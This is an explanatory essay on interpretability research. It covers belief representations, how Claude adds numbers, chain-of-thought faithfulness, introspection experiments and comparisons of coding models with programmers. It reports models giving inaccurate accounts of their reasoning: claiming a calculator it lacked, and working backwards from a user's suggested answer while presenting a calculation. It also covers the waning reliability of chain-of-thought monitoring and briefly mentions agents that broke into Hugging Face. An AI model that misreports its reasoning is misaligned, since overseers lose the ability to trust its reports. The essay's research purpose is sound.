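It matters more whether the retrieved belief has the effects a belief should have. If Bob wrongly thinks a jug contains water, a model that represents his belief should predict that he will pour from it for a customer who asks for water, and that he will be surprised when the customer complains. Zhu and colleagues have some evidence of this. The combined direction they found using questions about beliefs also helped Mistral predict what characters would do. When characters were mistaken, its score rose modestly, from 30% to 40%, so it was still wrong more often than right.

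Interventions also have weaknesses. Adding a vector can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so the result may reveal little about how the network normally works. Networks can also respond to disturbance in unexpected ways, as in the experiments on types, where even random vectors corrected some errors. Copying activations from another story, as Prakash and colleagues did, is safer because the model produced those activations itself, but they studied only three models and a few kinds of short story.

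Researchers also choose what to call the patterns they find. Zhu and colleagues describe the probe for the facts of the story as a probe for the model's own belief. It would be just as accurate to say that it detects what the story states, which a model could track without believing. Likewise, the tag for seeing might stand for access to information of any kind, including hearing about something later. A story in which Carla tells Bob about the coffee could help show whether the tag is specific to seeing.

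The problem is harder when a tool produces the labels. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. A tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian, which sounds like a false belief about a person. Investigators later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. The model may have learned to detect traces of another language in English text and reply in that language, without representing anything about the writer.

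As of October 2026, no published study appears to have looked inside a working coding agent for representations of a programmer's beliefs. Studies of how models represent beliefs and users have relied on stories and chats, while the studies of code examined programs. One obstacle is that outside researchers can't read the activations of the leading commercial agents, but they could start with agents built on open models.

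The restaurant experiment suggests intervening in Dana's agent at the line of the version history that records who approved Ravi's change, which corresponds to the sentence about Bob seeing Carla. Researchers would copy the activations at that line from a session in which Dana approved the change into one in which someone else did, and see whether the agent stopped explaining the change to Dana. They could also check whether the line affects the agent's reply through matching tags, as in the restaurant stories.

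The experiment would be much harder to run than the original because the line might be thousands of tokens away from the reply, and the agent would read it while trying to fix a display bug, without being asked what Dana believes. If the copied activations had no effect, the agent might lack a representation of her belief, or it might have one that it didn't use for this task. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by repeating the test after asking the agent directly whether Dana knows about the change.

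## Whether a model's account of its reasoning matches its computation

The easiest way to find out what an agent thinks Dana believes is to ask it. Coding agents also volunteer this information. An agent that deletes the conversion from Dana's display code might add, "I assumed you expected the function to return UTC." The agent appears to be reporting that it had a belief about Dana and that this belief influenced the repair.

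Such a statement can be right about Dana but misreport why the agent acted. Suppose the agent deleted the conversion only because it was redundant, then added the kind of sentence helpful engineers write. Dana did expect UTC, but the explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not match the computation that produced the answer. If Dana had instead copied the conversion from elsewhere without understanding it, an agent that really acted on that assumption about her would be describing its reasoning faithfully but would be mistaken about her.

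Researchers have mostly tested faithfulness on arithmetic, logic puzzles and general questions, and hardly ever on code.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one when they traced the model's computation.

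The network computes the answer's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. For the size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

The last digit and the estimate together determine the answer, so the network doesn't have to carry a digit. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

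Claude's explanation was partly right, since it uses the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, as many people do. But the researchers found no step corresponding to carrying the 1. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that made its answers more accurate. This process doesn't force the explanation to match the method.

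Other researchers have also found that models add in ways schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, describes a network that solves several small remainder problems at once. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10.

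These mechanisms are alien in that they differ from the written method people learn, but people can still describe each step in ordinary mathematical terms.

### How the paths were traced, and what the method misses

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they found the two paths:

1. They trained a substitute for the parts of the network that process each token separately. The largest version for Claude had 30 million features, and a training penalty kept the number active on any one token to a few hundred.
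2. For a single prompt, they copied the original model's attention. They also added corrections wherever the substitute's output differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them.
4. They discarded minor contributions, grouped similar features by hand and labelled each group by what activates it. For addition, they could check the labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
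5. They checked the result with causal interventions on the original model.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98. The size estimate was mostly intact, but the last digit was wrong. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59 instead, Claude answered 91. These interventions confirm that the last digit has a path of its own, but they don't fully explain how that path works. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 8, since 9 plus 9 is 18, but the second answer would then have ended in 2, since 6 plus 6 is 12.

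The method also misses a good deal. For Claude, the substitute's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller model, the uncorrected substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The method also takes attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one earlier word rather than another. When Claude correctly chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the trace showed little more than information moving from the right option to the answer, and did not show how Claude identified that option. Lindsey and colleagues say that they gain satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

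The evidence that Claude uses the two paths is strong, because altering them changed its answer. The evidence that it never carries is weaker, since a carrying step could be hidden in the part of the network the substitute doesn't capture. But it would be odd for a hidden step to contribute most to the answer when the visible paths already determine it.

In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude correctly completes the line of code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing 9, but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result in the multiplication. The 9 never appears in the output. A coding agent may similarly rely on an assumption about its user that it never writes down.

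### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and the model can use it in later steps. It is therefore more likely to match the model's computation than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still mislead.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it got its result from the square root of 64, as it claimed. The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't compute directly. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The trace suggested that it was guessing, though the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation they hadn't detected.

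In the third, the user said he had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude still had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. It had worked backwards from 4, though the text looked like a calculation leading to 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When they made similar suggestions about the square root, Claude always reached the correct result, despite some second-guessing.

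A coding agent could do the same with a diagnosis. Dana says she has a display bug, and an agent might write what looks like an open-minded investigation that ends by blaming the display code, even though her description had determined the conclusion from the start.

Researchers can look for a mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its computation without examining the network's internals. They add a hint to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a chain of thought that rationalised the answer.

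*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its chain of thought acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be because a model has to argue against a harmful hint but can accept a helpful one without mentioning it. A developer who read the chains of thought only when something looked wrong would overestimate how much they disclose.

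*Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. That comparison used only one kind of hint, which appeals to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Models also write unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary test questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

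A more direct test is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still give the correct answer. In those cases, the answer apparently didn't depend on the text as written, although a model may notice an inserted mistake and correct it without saying so. Researchers could test Dana's agent by replacing "Dana hasn't seen Ravi's change" with "Dana approved Ravi's change" in its chain of thought. If the agent still explained the change as if Dana didn't know about it, the original sentence probably wasn't the reason.

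### How far to rely on a chain of thought

In Persuasion's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says a model's chain of thought is worth reading because it often reveals something, but that it is one more output of the network and not a complete account of its computation. Developers train models not to write offensive or biased text, which may also stop them from writing down biased reasoning that still affects their answers. A model may also use familiar words with meanings that differ from ours.

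Bau's student Koyena Pal copied chains of thought from one model into another. When the chains came from stronger models, the second model tended to reach similar conclusions. This preliminary result suggests that other models can use the text, but it doesn't show that the first model relied on the reasoning in the text to reach its own answer.

The difficulty may be growing. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI can rely less and less on chains of thought for monitoring. Investigators still have to draw conclusions from the evidence they have. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the behaviour and reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face and attributed a motive to them.

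A coding agent's log provides some evidence that isn't available in a chat. If an agent writes that it checked whether Dana had seen the change, the log shows whether it opened the version history, but not whether what it found there affected the repair.

### Can a model detect its own internal states?

An agent's report of its assumption about Dana would be more credible if the agent could detect its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tests several Claude models for this ability. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and would have been different had the model's state been different. The model also can't have learned about the state just by reading its own earlier output, and it must register internally that it is in the state before saying so. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet the last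 condition.

Claude's account of its addition fails the first condition. A model that calls itself a language model meets the first but may fail the second, because it could have learned the phrase in training.

In the main experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into the model's activations and asked whether it detected one. He obtained the pattern for a word by recording the activations when the model was about to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, then added the pattern to its activations in some trials. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the models never reported detecting a thought.

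To check whether the injected patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. In the successful trials, it reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. It did much worse when it hadn't been told about injected thoughts and was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, giving answers that suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

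Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a model saying "I assumed you wanted X". He gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the reply, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model apparently compared the word with what it had been about to say.

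The model also made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind, when the real cause was the injection. So a model can use its earlier state to judge whether it intended something and still invent the explanation. An agent might correctly report that it had assumed Dana expected UTC, but misreport what led to that assumption.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. An agent with only this ability might notice that its state was odd without being able to say what it had assumed. The injected concepts were also single words or simple themes, and Lindsey leaves open whether models can introspect on whole propositions, such as "Dana thinks the function returns UTC".

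Bau described preliminary work by another student, David Atkinson, that comes closer to a coding assistant's knowledge of its user. Atkinson trained models on the choices of an invented ice-cream buyer, who might prefer chocolate to fruit flavours and large cones to small ones. He then asked the models to rate how much this person valued each quality. Large models could do this, even though they had been trained only on choices. A model seemed able to report the preferences when training had stored them in early layers of the network, but not when they were too close to the output. If this result holds up, a coding agent might act on a user's preference that it can't report.

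Lindsey speculates that some introspective abilities may have developed out of theory of mind. On this account, the assistant is one more character whose words the model has to produce, so the model may use similar mechanisms to report what the assistant "thinks" and what somebody in a story thinks.

### Representations a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a model can report. They were inspired by global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic, while a small part becomes available for people to talk about and reason with deliberately.

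Researchers can search for such representations with an older tool, the logit lens. It applies the network's last step, which turns activations into words, to the activations in earlier layers. Bau describes using it on a model that was translating the Spanish word "gato" into Portuguese, where the word for cat is the same. Halfway through the network, the lens showed English words such as "cat" and "feline", which indicates that the model had not simply copied the word.

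A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. It can therefore identify concepts the model is ready to write about, even if it doesn't. The researchers call the representations of these concepts the J-space.

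Anthropic reports that a model can describe what is in its J-space, hold a concept there when asked, and use the space for intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write down. Anthropic says that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls "higher-order cognitive functions".

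Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They helped develop the workspace theory, so they are well qualified to judge the comparison. However, they discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is less like an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which explains the method and reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

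The distinction could help explain the addition example. If the network adds without using the J-space, Claude couldn't report the method and would have to fall back on the explanation it had read most often. Researchers could test this by checking whether the estimate of 92 appears in the J-space while a model adds.

If Dana's agent represents her belief in the J-space, it could both report the belief and use it for several purposes, such as choosing which files to check and deciding what to tell her. A representation outside the J-space might still affect the repair without the agent being able to mention it. But finding "UTC" in the J-space wouldn't show whether her belief is represented there, because the agent would probably be ready to mention UTC just from reading the code.

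### People misreport their reasons too

Human explanations are often unfaithful too. Bau's example is a person who jumps into the street and can't say why, because it was a split-second decision. Native English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", but many will make up a reason on the spot if asked why. Like Claude, they can't observe how their skill works, but they have learned plausible explanations from other people.

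The comparison with people is weaker for deliberate reasoning. A person who adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 will usually say so, since she remembers taking those steps. Claude described steps that, as far as anyone can tell, it never took. Someone used to human explanations could therefore trust a model's account of its arithmetic too readily. It is fairer to compare Claude's addition to a human reflex, although most people don't add two-digit numbers by reflex.

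A faithful explanation need not describe every mechanism. People reported their preferences and ambitions accurately long before they knew that neurons existed. An agent that retrieved Dana's belief through something like the lookback mechanism could truthfully say that it warned her because she seemed to have missed the change, without mentioning tags or layers. Claude's account of carrying fails even this more lenient standard, because carrying would have been a step in the arithmetic rather than a detail of the underlying mechanism.

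Models' explanations are easier to test than people's. Researchers can rerun a model with one belief changed and compare its repair, its message and its explanation, which they can't do with a person. But a person will often remember an assumption a week later. An agent that starts a new session may have only the code and a few notes to go on. If Dana then asks why it deleted the conversion, it can only infer the reason from the record, as any other engineer could.

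An agent's statement about its reasoning can be useful to the user even if it is unfaithful. If the agent writes that it assumed she expected UTC, she either learns that the function no longer returns UTC or can reply that she already knew. The agent reads her reply before continuing, so the correction can improve its later work even if the assumption played no part in the first repair.

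## How far models' ways of handling code differ from human ones

Calling a coding model alien implies a comparison with people, but practitioners who use the word seldom make one. The right comparison depends on what they mean by "alien". If they mean that the model works by non-human mechanisms, researchers can check whether it relies on the same information as programmers do. If they mean that it has an unfamiliar mix of strengths and failures, researchers have to compare its mistakes with people's. If they mean that it uses concepts people lack words for, researchers can look for such a concept and see whether people can learn it. If they mean only that the model is poorly understood, no comparison is needed.

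### Which words in a task matter

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, asked whether models rely on the same words in a task description as programmers. They used 1,138 short Python tasks. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered important, about 7 out of 30 in a typical task. The researchers measured the programmers' agreement with Cohen's kappa,

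κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The programmers scored about 0.73 on most of the tasks, though they had first agreed on which kinds of words should count.

For the models, Kou and colleagues measured how much each word of the prompt affected the program. One method replaced a word with a plausible substitute, had the model write the program again and measured how much its text changed. By this method, the agreement between each of six models and the programmers was below 0.3 on a scale similar to kappa. GPT-4, the most capable model, agreed with them least. The researchers suggest that very large models may have developed their own reasoning strategy.

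Their other results make this less convincing. When they compared the ten most important words, GPT-4 had the lowest agreement with humans of the six models by the substitution method (0.17) but the highest by a method that deletes words (0.20). A small model called CodeParrot reached 0.48 by a third method, which uses the network's internal attention scores. So how human GPT-4 looks depends on how researchers measure agreement.

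The study also compares programmers' reports of which words seemed important with scores that show which words changed the models' output. People may be wrong about what influences them, as they may be when explaining their reasoning, so a fairer comparison would also give programmers the altered task descriptions and check whether their programs changed.

Earlier comparisons also gave mixed results. According to *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024), one study found that a model's attention resembled where programmers looked while answering questions about code, and another found some overlap during bug repair. A third found little agreement when people and models summarised code. Agreement seems to depend heavily on the task and the measure.

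### Programs in brains and networks

*Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks* (Srikant, Lipkin and colleagues, 2022) compared models with programmers' brains. It used existing recordings of 24 people who each read 72 Python programs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The programs were three to ten lines long, and participants had to work out each one's output in their heads.

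The researchers focused on two groups of brain regions. The language system responds to speech and writing, while the Multiple Demand system is active in many kinds of difficult problem, including logic. For each participant, they trained a linear model to predict, from activity in one of these systems, how a code model represented the same program. The predictions were better than chance for all eight code models, which ranged from simple word counts to neural networks.

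The researchers also tested a much cruder representation as a baseline. They gave every token a random list of numbers and added up the lists for each program, so the result reflects which tokens a program contains but not their order or meaning. Activity in the Multiple Demand system predicted only three of the eight models significantly better than it predicted this baseline, and one of those three just counts tokens. Much of the apparent similarity could therefore come from the person and the model reading the same symbols.

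Activity in the Multiple Demand system also predicted how many steps a program takes to run, and was a better predictor than activity in the language system. People presumably represent something about execution when they work out a program's output, and Jin and Rinard's network seemed to represent something similar about Karel's commands. But a brain and a network can hold the same information and process it quite differently. Srikant and colleagues also acknowledge that their programs were too simple to show what happens when a programmer reads a large project.

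### Comparing mistakes

Kou's team also examined 211 wrong programs, 172 from a small model called CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4. One task was to write a function that recognises an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's function required at least one "b", and the words "followed by zero or more" had little effect on its program. The researchers could explain 31% of CodeGen's errors by patterns of this kind, but only three of GPT-4's.

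Neither result shows that the errors are alien. A hurried person could easily miss "zero or more", and an error that researchers can't explain by attention may still be common among people. The researchers didn't ask programmers to solve the tasks, so there are no human errors to compare with the models' errors.

Researchers could make the comparison with kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. In a made-up example, a model and a programmer each solve 80% of a set of tasks. They would get the same result, both succeeding or both failing, on 68% of the tasks by chance. If their results match on 70%, kappa is only about 0.06, and their failures are almost unrelated despite the equal scores. If their results match on 94%, kappa is about 0.81, and they mostly fail on the same tasks. Researchers would also need to compare programmers with one another, since two people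 with different training may fail on different tasks.

The models in Kou's study are now old, and current agents run their programs and revise them. They still make mistakes that look strange, such as copying Sottiaux's typo into a file. They also leave out safety checks that are missing from nearby code, as Sun and colleagues found, but human developers copy nearby code too. To show that this failure differs from human ones, researchers would have to give people the same unfinished projects and see how often they leave out the check.

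### A system that never saw human code

Coding agents learn from vast numbers of programs written by people. Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023), in *Alien Coding*, built a system that learned without any. Its task was to write programs that generate sequences of whole numbers from an online encyclopedia with more than 350,000 entries. It worked in a loop:

1. The system generated programs at random.
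2. It ran them and checked whether their output matched any sequence in the encyclopedia.
3. For each sequence it had matched, it kept the shortest and the fastest program.
4. It trained a translation network to turn sequences into these programs.
5. The network proposed new programs for every sequence, and the system returned to the second step.

After 190 rounds, which took three months on a server with four graphics processors, it had programs for more than 78,000 sequences. One of the sequences begins 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3. It counts up from 0 repeatedly, going one number further each time. The system found a program for it, shown here in Python with new variable names and a simpler layout:

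```python
def g(n):
    a = n
    for b in range(1, 2 + n // (1 + (2 + 2)) + 1):
        if b <= a:
            a = a - b
    return a
```

The input n is a position in the sequence, counting from 0. The program subtracts 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, until the next number is too large to subtract. For position 7, it subtracts 1, 2 and 3, which leaves 1. That is the right answer, because the first three runs take up six places and position 7 is the second place in the fourth run.

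Each operation is ordinary arithmetic, and a patient reader can check the program by hand. Its purpose is harder to see, because the variables are single letters, as in the original, and there are no comments. It writes 5 as `1 + (2 + 2)` because the system's language has only the constants 0, 1 and 2. The strangest part is the number of repetitions, 2 + n // 5, where `//` means division rounded down. Nothing in the program explains this formula, which is a simple estimate that happens to be large enough. At position 5,000, the loop runs 1,002 times, although 99 would be enough. The system tried more than 80 such estimates in its programs, and some were too small for larger inputs.

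The program also turned out to be useful for storing two numbers in one. The system's language allows only two variables at a time, but adding up the fifth powers of a number's divisors naturally takes three. The system got around this by packing a pair (a, b), where a is at least as large as b, into the single number

a(a + 1)/2 + b.

The pair (3, 1) becomes 7, and the program above recovers the 1 from the 7. Mathematicians already knew similar methods, such as the Cantor pairing function. The system apparently reinvented a human idea because it worked under a restriction that human programmers seldom face. So some of the strangeness comes from the language, which people designed, rather than from the way the system learns.

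By "alien", Gauthier and colleagues mean that the system develops its programs without human guidance. This describes the programs' origin and isn't one of the four senses, since such programs can still use familiar concepts. A coding agent can write clear code with sensible names because it has learned from human code, just as Claude described the schoolbook method of addition after adding the numbers another way. Readable code is therefore weak evidence that a model works as a programmer does.

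Programmers may benefit more than models from naming pieces of code because human memory is limited. Names let them reuse code without keeping its details in mind. The researchers let later versions of their system define reusable pieces too, but this brought no clear improvement. They suggest that the system may have less trouble than people with code written out in full, although they call the comparison preliminary.

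### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in its network that human players lacked, then tried to teach those concepts to human players.

They defined a concept as a unit of useful knowledge and represented it as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Their method looked for directions that could explain a plan spanning several moves, and favoured those that involved few activations. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if it could be taught to another AI system that didn't already know it. They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

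In one chess position, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 so that its pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles like this one and were then shown the moves AlphaZero played. Afterwards they were better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested they understood the plans behind them.

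Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero's chess is the best evidence that a network can have useful concepts that people lack, and that people can learn some of them. The concepts were partly familiar, since they often combined known chess ideas in ways that broke traditional principles. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, while AlphaZero isn't bound by these expectations.

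The study is weaker evidence of how many such concepts people could learn. The researchers had discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another AI system, and they searched only for concepts that a single direction can represent. Their four pupils were also among the people best equipped to learn them. Some of the pupils' improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles.

Programming researchers could try something similar. They could look for methods that a coding model uses often but people rarely use, show examples to expert programmers, and test whether the experts then solve new problems better. Code has an advantage here because a computer can check many solutions automatically.

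### Should models become more like people?

A coding model probably shares many concepts with programmers, because it learns from their code, comments and discussions. When a programmer names a variable `tax_rate`, for example, the concept of a tax rate helps predict the next line. People and models also face the same constraints, since a sorting program has to put things in order whoever writes it. Gauthier and colleagues open their paper with a remark by the mathematician Richard Hamming that alien mathematics must resemble ours because aliens face the same physical laws.

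The broader Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained with different objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes that researchers have found this convergence by most measures of similarity. It also offers some theoretical support for the idea that agents learning from similar data should share parts of their internal representations.

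Even if the hypothesis is true, models might not become more like people, because networks could converge on a representation that no human shares. For models to become more like us, human brains must also be approaching the same model of reality, despite their different bodies, senses and needs. For code, Srikant's brain recordings support this only weakly.

The argument that models handle code differently from people starts with how each learns and works. A person learns to program after years of using her body and talking to other people, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. A model learns from far more text than anyone could read and can process thousands of lines together, but it may start the next session with only a few notes. The philosopher Aaron Sloman described a "space of possible minds" in which human minds occupy only one region. His idea is a useful warning against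 assuming that every capable system thinks as we do, but it doesn't establish where a particular model lies in that space.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that larger models won't automatically close the gap between models and people. They note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons nobody can understand. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, because these will do things people don't yet know how to do.

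Both arguments may be right about different stages of training. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting what people write, so it should favour human concepts. Test training rewards any program that works, which is closer to how AlphaZero learned. Researchers could compare the same model before and after test training, using the measures in Kou's study and the overlap between the model's failures and programmers'. If the model became less like people on both, that would be evidence that test training makes coding models more alien.

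### Could people understand an alien concept?

In a thought experiment from a blog post about "alien data structures", people find a computer built by a civilisation whose mathematics and logic developed separately from ours. According to the summary of the argument in *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, a reply to the post, experimenting on the computer may not reveal much because the investigators lack the right concepts for what they observe. They might do better to think hard about what problems the computer solves and how their own thinking works.

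The reply is that physics is just as strange, and people have already worked it out. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists developed an early quantum theory that everyone knew was inconsistent but that agreed with many measurements. Heisenberg later found a better theory, partly by reorganising its tables of numbers. On this view, researchers can start with crude concepts and reach better ones if experiments keep correcting them.

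Commenters objected that physics may be unusually easy. Physicists can collect almost unlimited data, and understanding the parts of a physical system often helps them understand the whole, which is less true in biology or economics. Neural networks share the first advantage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe every activation exactly and repeat experiments perfectly. But the objection about parts and wholes remains, because researchers can know every part of a network and still don't yet understand how the whole works.

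The parable also exaggerates how foreign coding models are. People design them, and they learn largely from human writing and produce programs in languages people invented. The parable fits the system in *Alien Coding* better, but people could still explain its method of packing two numbers into one. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reaches the more moderate conclusion that neural networks in general may learn both human and non-human concepts.

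### New words for machine concepts

If a model has concepts that people lack, researchers need a way to refer to them, and Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words. They give "high-quality code" as an example of something that models and people probably understand differently. Using the human phrase for the model's version could lead researchers to assume the two are the same. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what it means.

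They also argue that a good word is a compromise between too much detail and too little. A full list of a network's calculations is exact but unmanageable, while a test score doesn't show why the model succeeded. People could describe a new concept in a long paragraph, but a word is easier to use and to combine with others.

Their method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the network takes as input. The researchers put the new word into prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each prompt with a response they want and one they don't. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding until the model is more likely to give the wanted responses. Nothing else in the network changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

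In the first experiment, Google's Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. A new word for diversity made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

The researchers trained another word to capture one of the model's own concepts instead of a human one. Gemma scored several of its responses to each request, and they trained the word on the contrast between the responses it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to provide a recipe, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. The effect on its scores was small, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

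Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts. They also asked the model to explain each new word, then put the explanation into the prompt in place of the word to see whether it had the same effect. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples each version closed, where 100% means a full match with the examples.

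| Concept | New word | Model's full description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, so existing vocabulary may be enough for concepts like these, which people had chosen and could already describe. A concept that came from a machine would be harder to describe. The researchers tried one such case, training a word for responses to which a stronger model assigned higher probability. The word gave some control over this property, while putting a few examples in the prompt generally did not.

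The researchers also found a word that models seem to interpret differently from people. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack", which they call a machine-only synonym for brevity. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

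This looks like a small case of two models converging on a meaning that people don't share, though both come from the same company and may have similar training. It is less certain that people don't share the meaning, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that the answer should leave things out. Researchers could test this by giving people the same instruction.

None of these experiments used code, but the method would suit it. Researchers could have a coding model rate its own programs, train a word on the ones it rated best and worst, and then ask it for programs that are good in the sense of that word. If programmers disliked the results, the model's standard for good code would differ from theirs, and the programs would show how.

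The same approach could help with Dana's agent. The agent might group together everybody whose code is likely to break after a change, whether they missed the news, misunderstood it or forgot about it, rather than divide programmers into those who know about the change and those who don't. Researchers could train a new word on the contrast between cases where the agent warns people and cases where it doesn't, then ask the agent what the word means. They would have to test its answer on new cases, because the agent might describe the category in familiar terms that don't quite fit.
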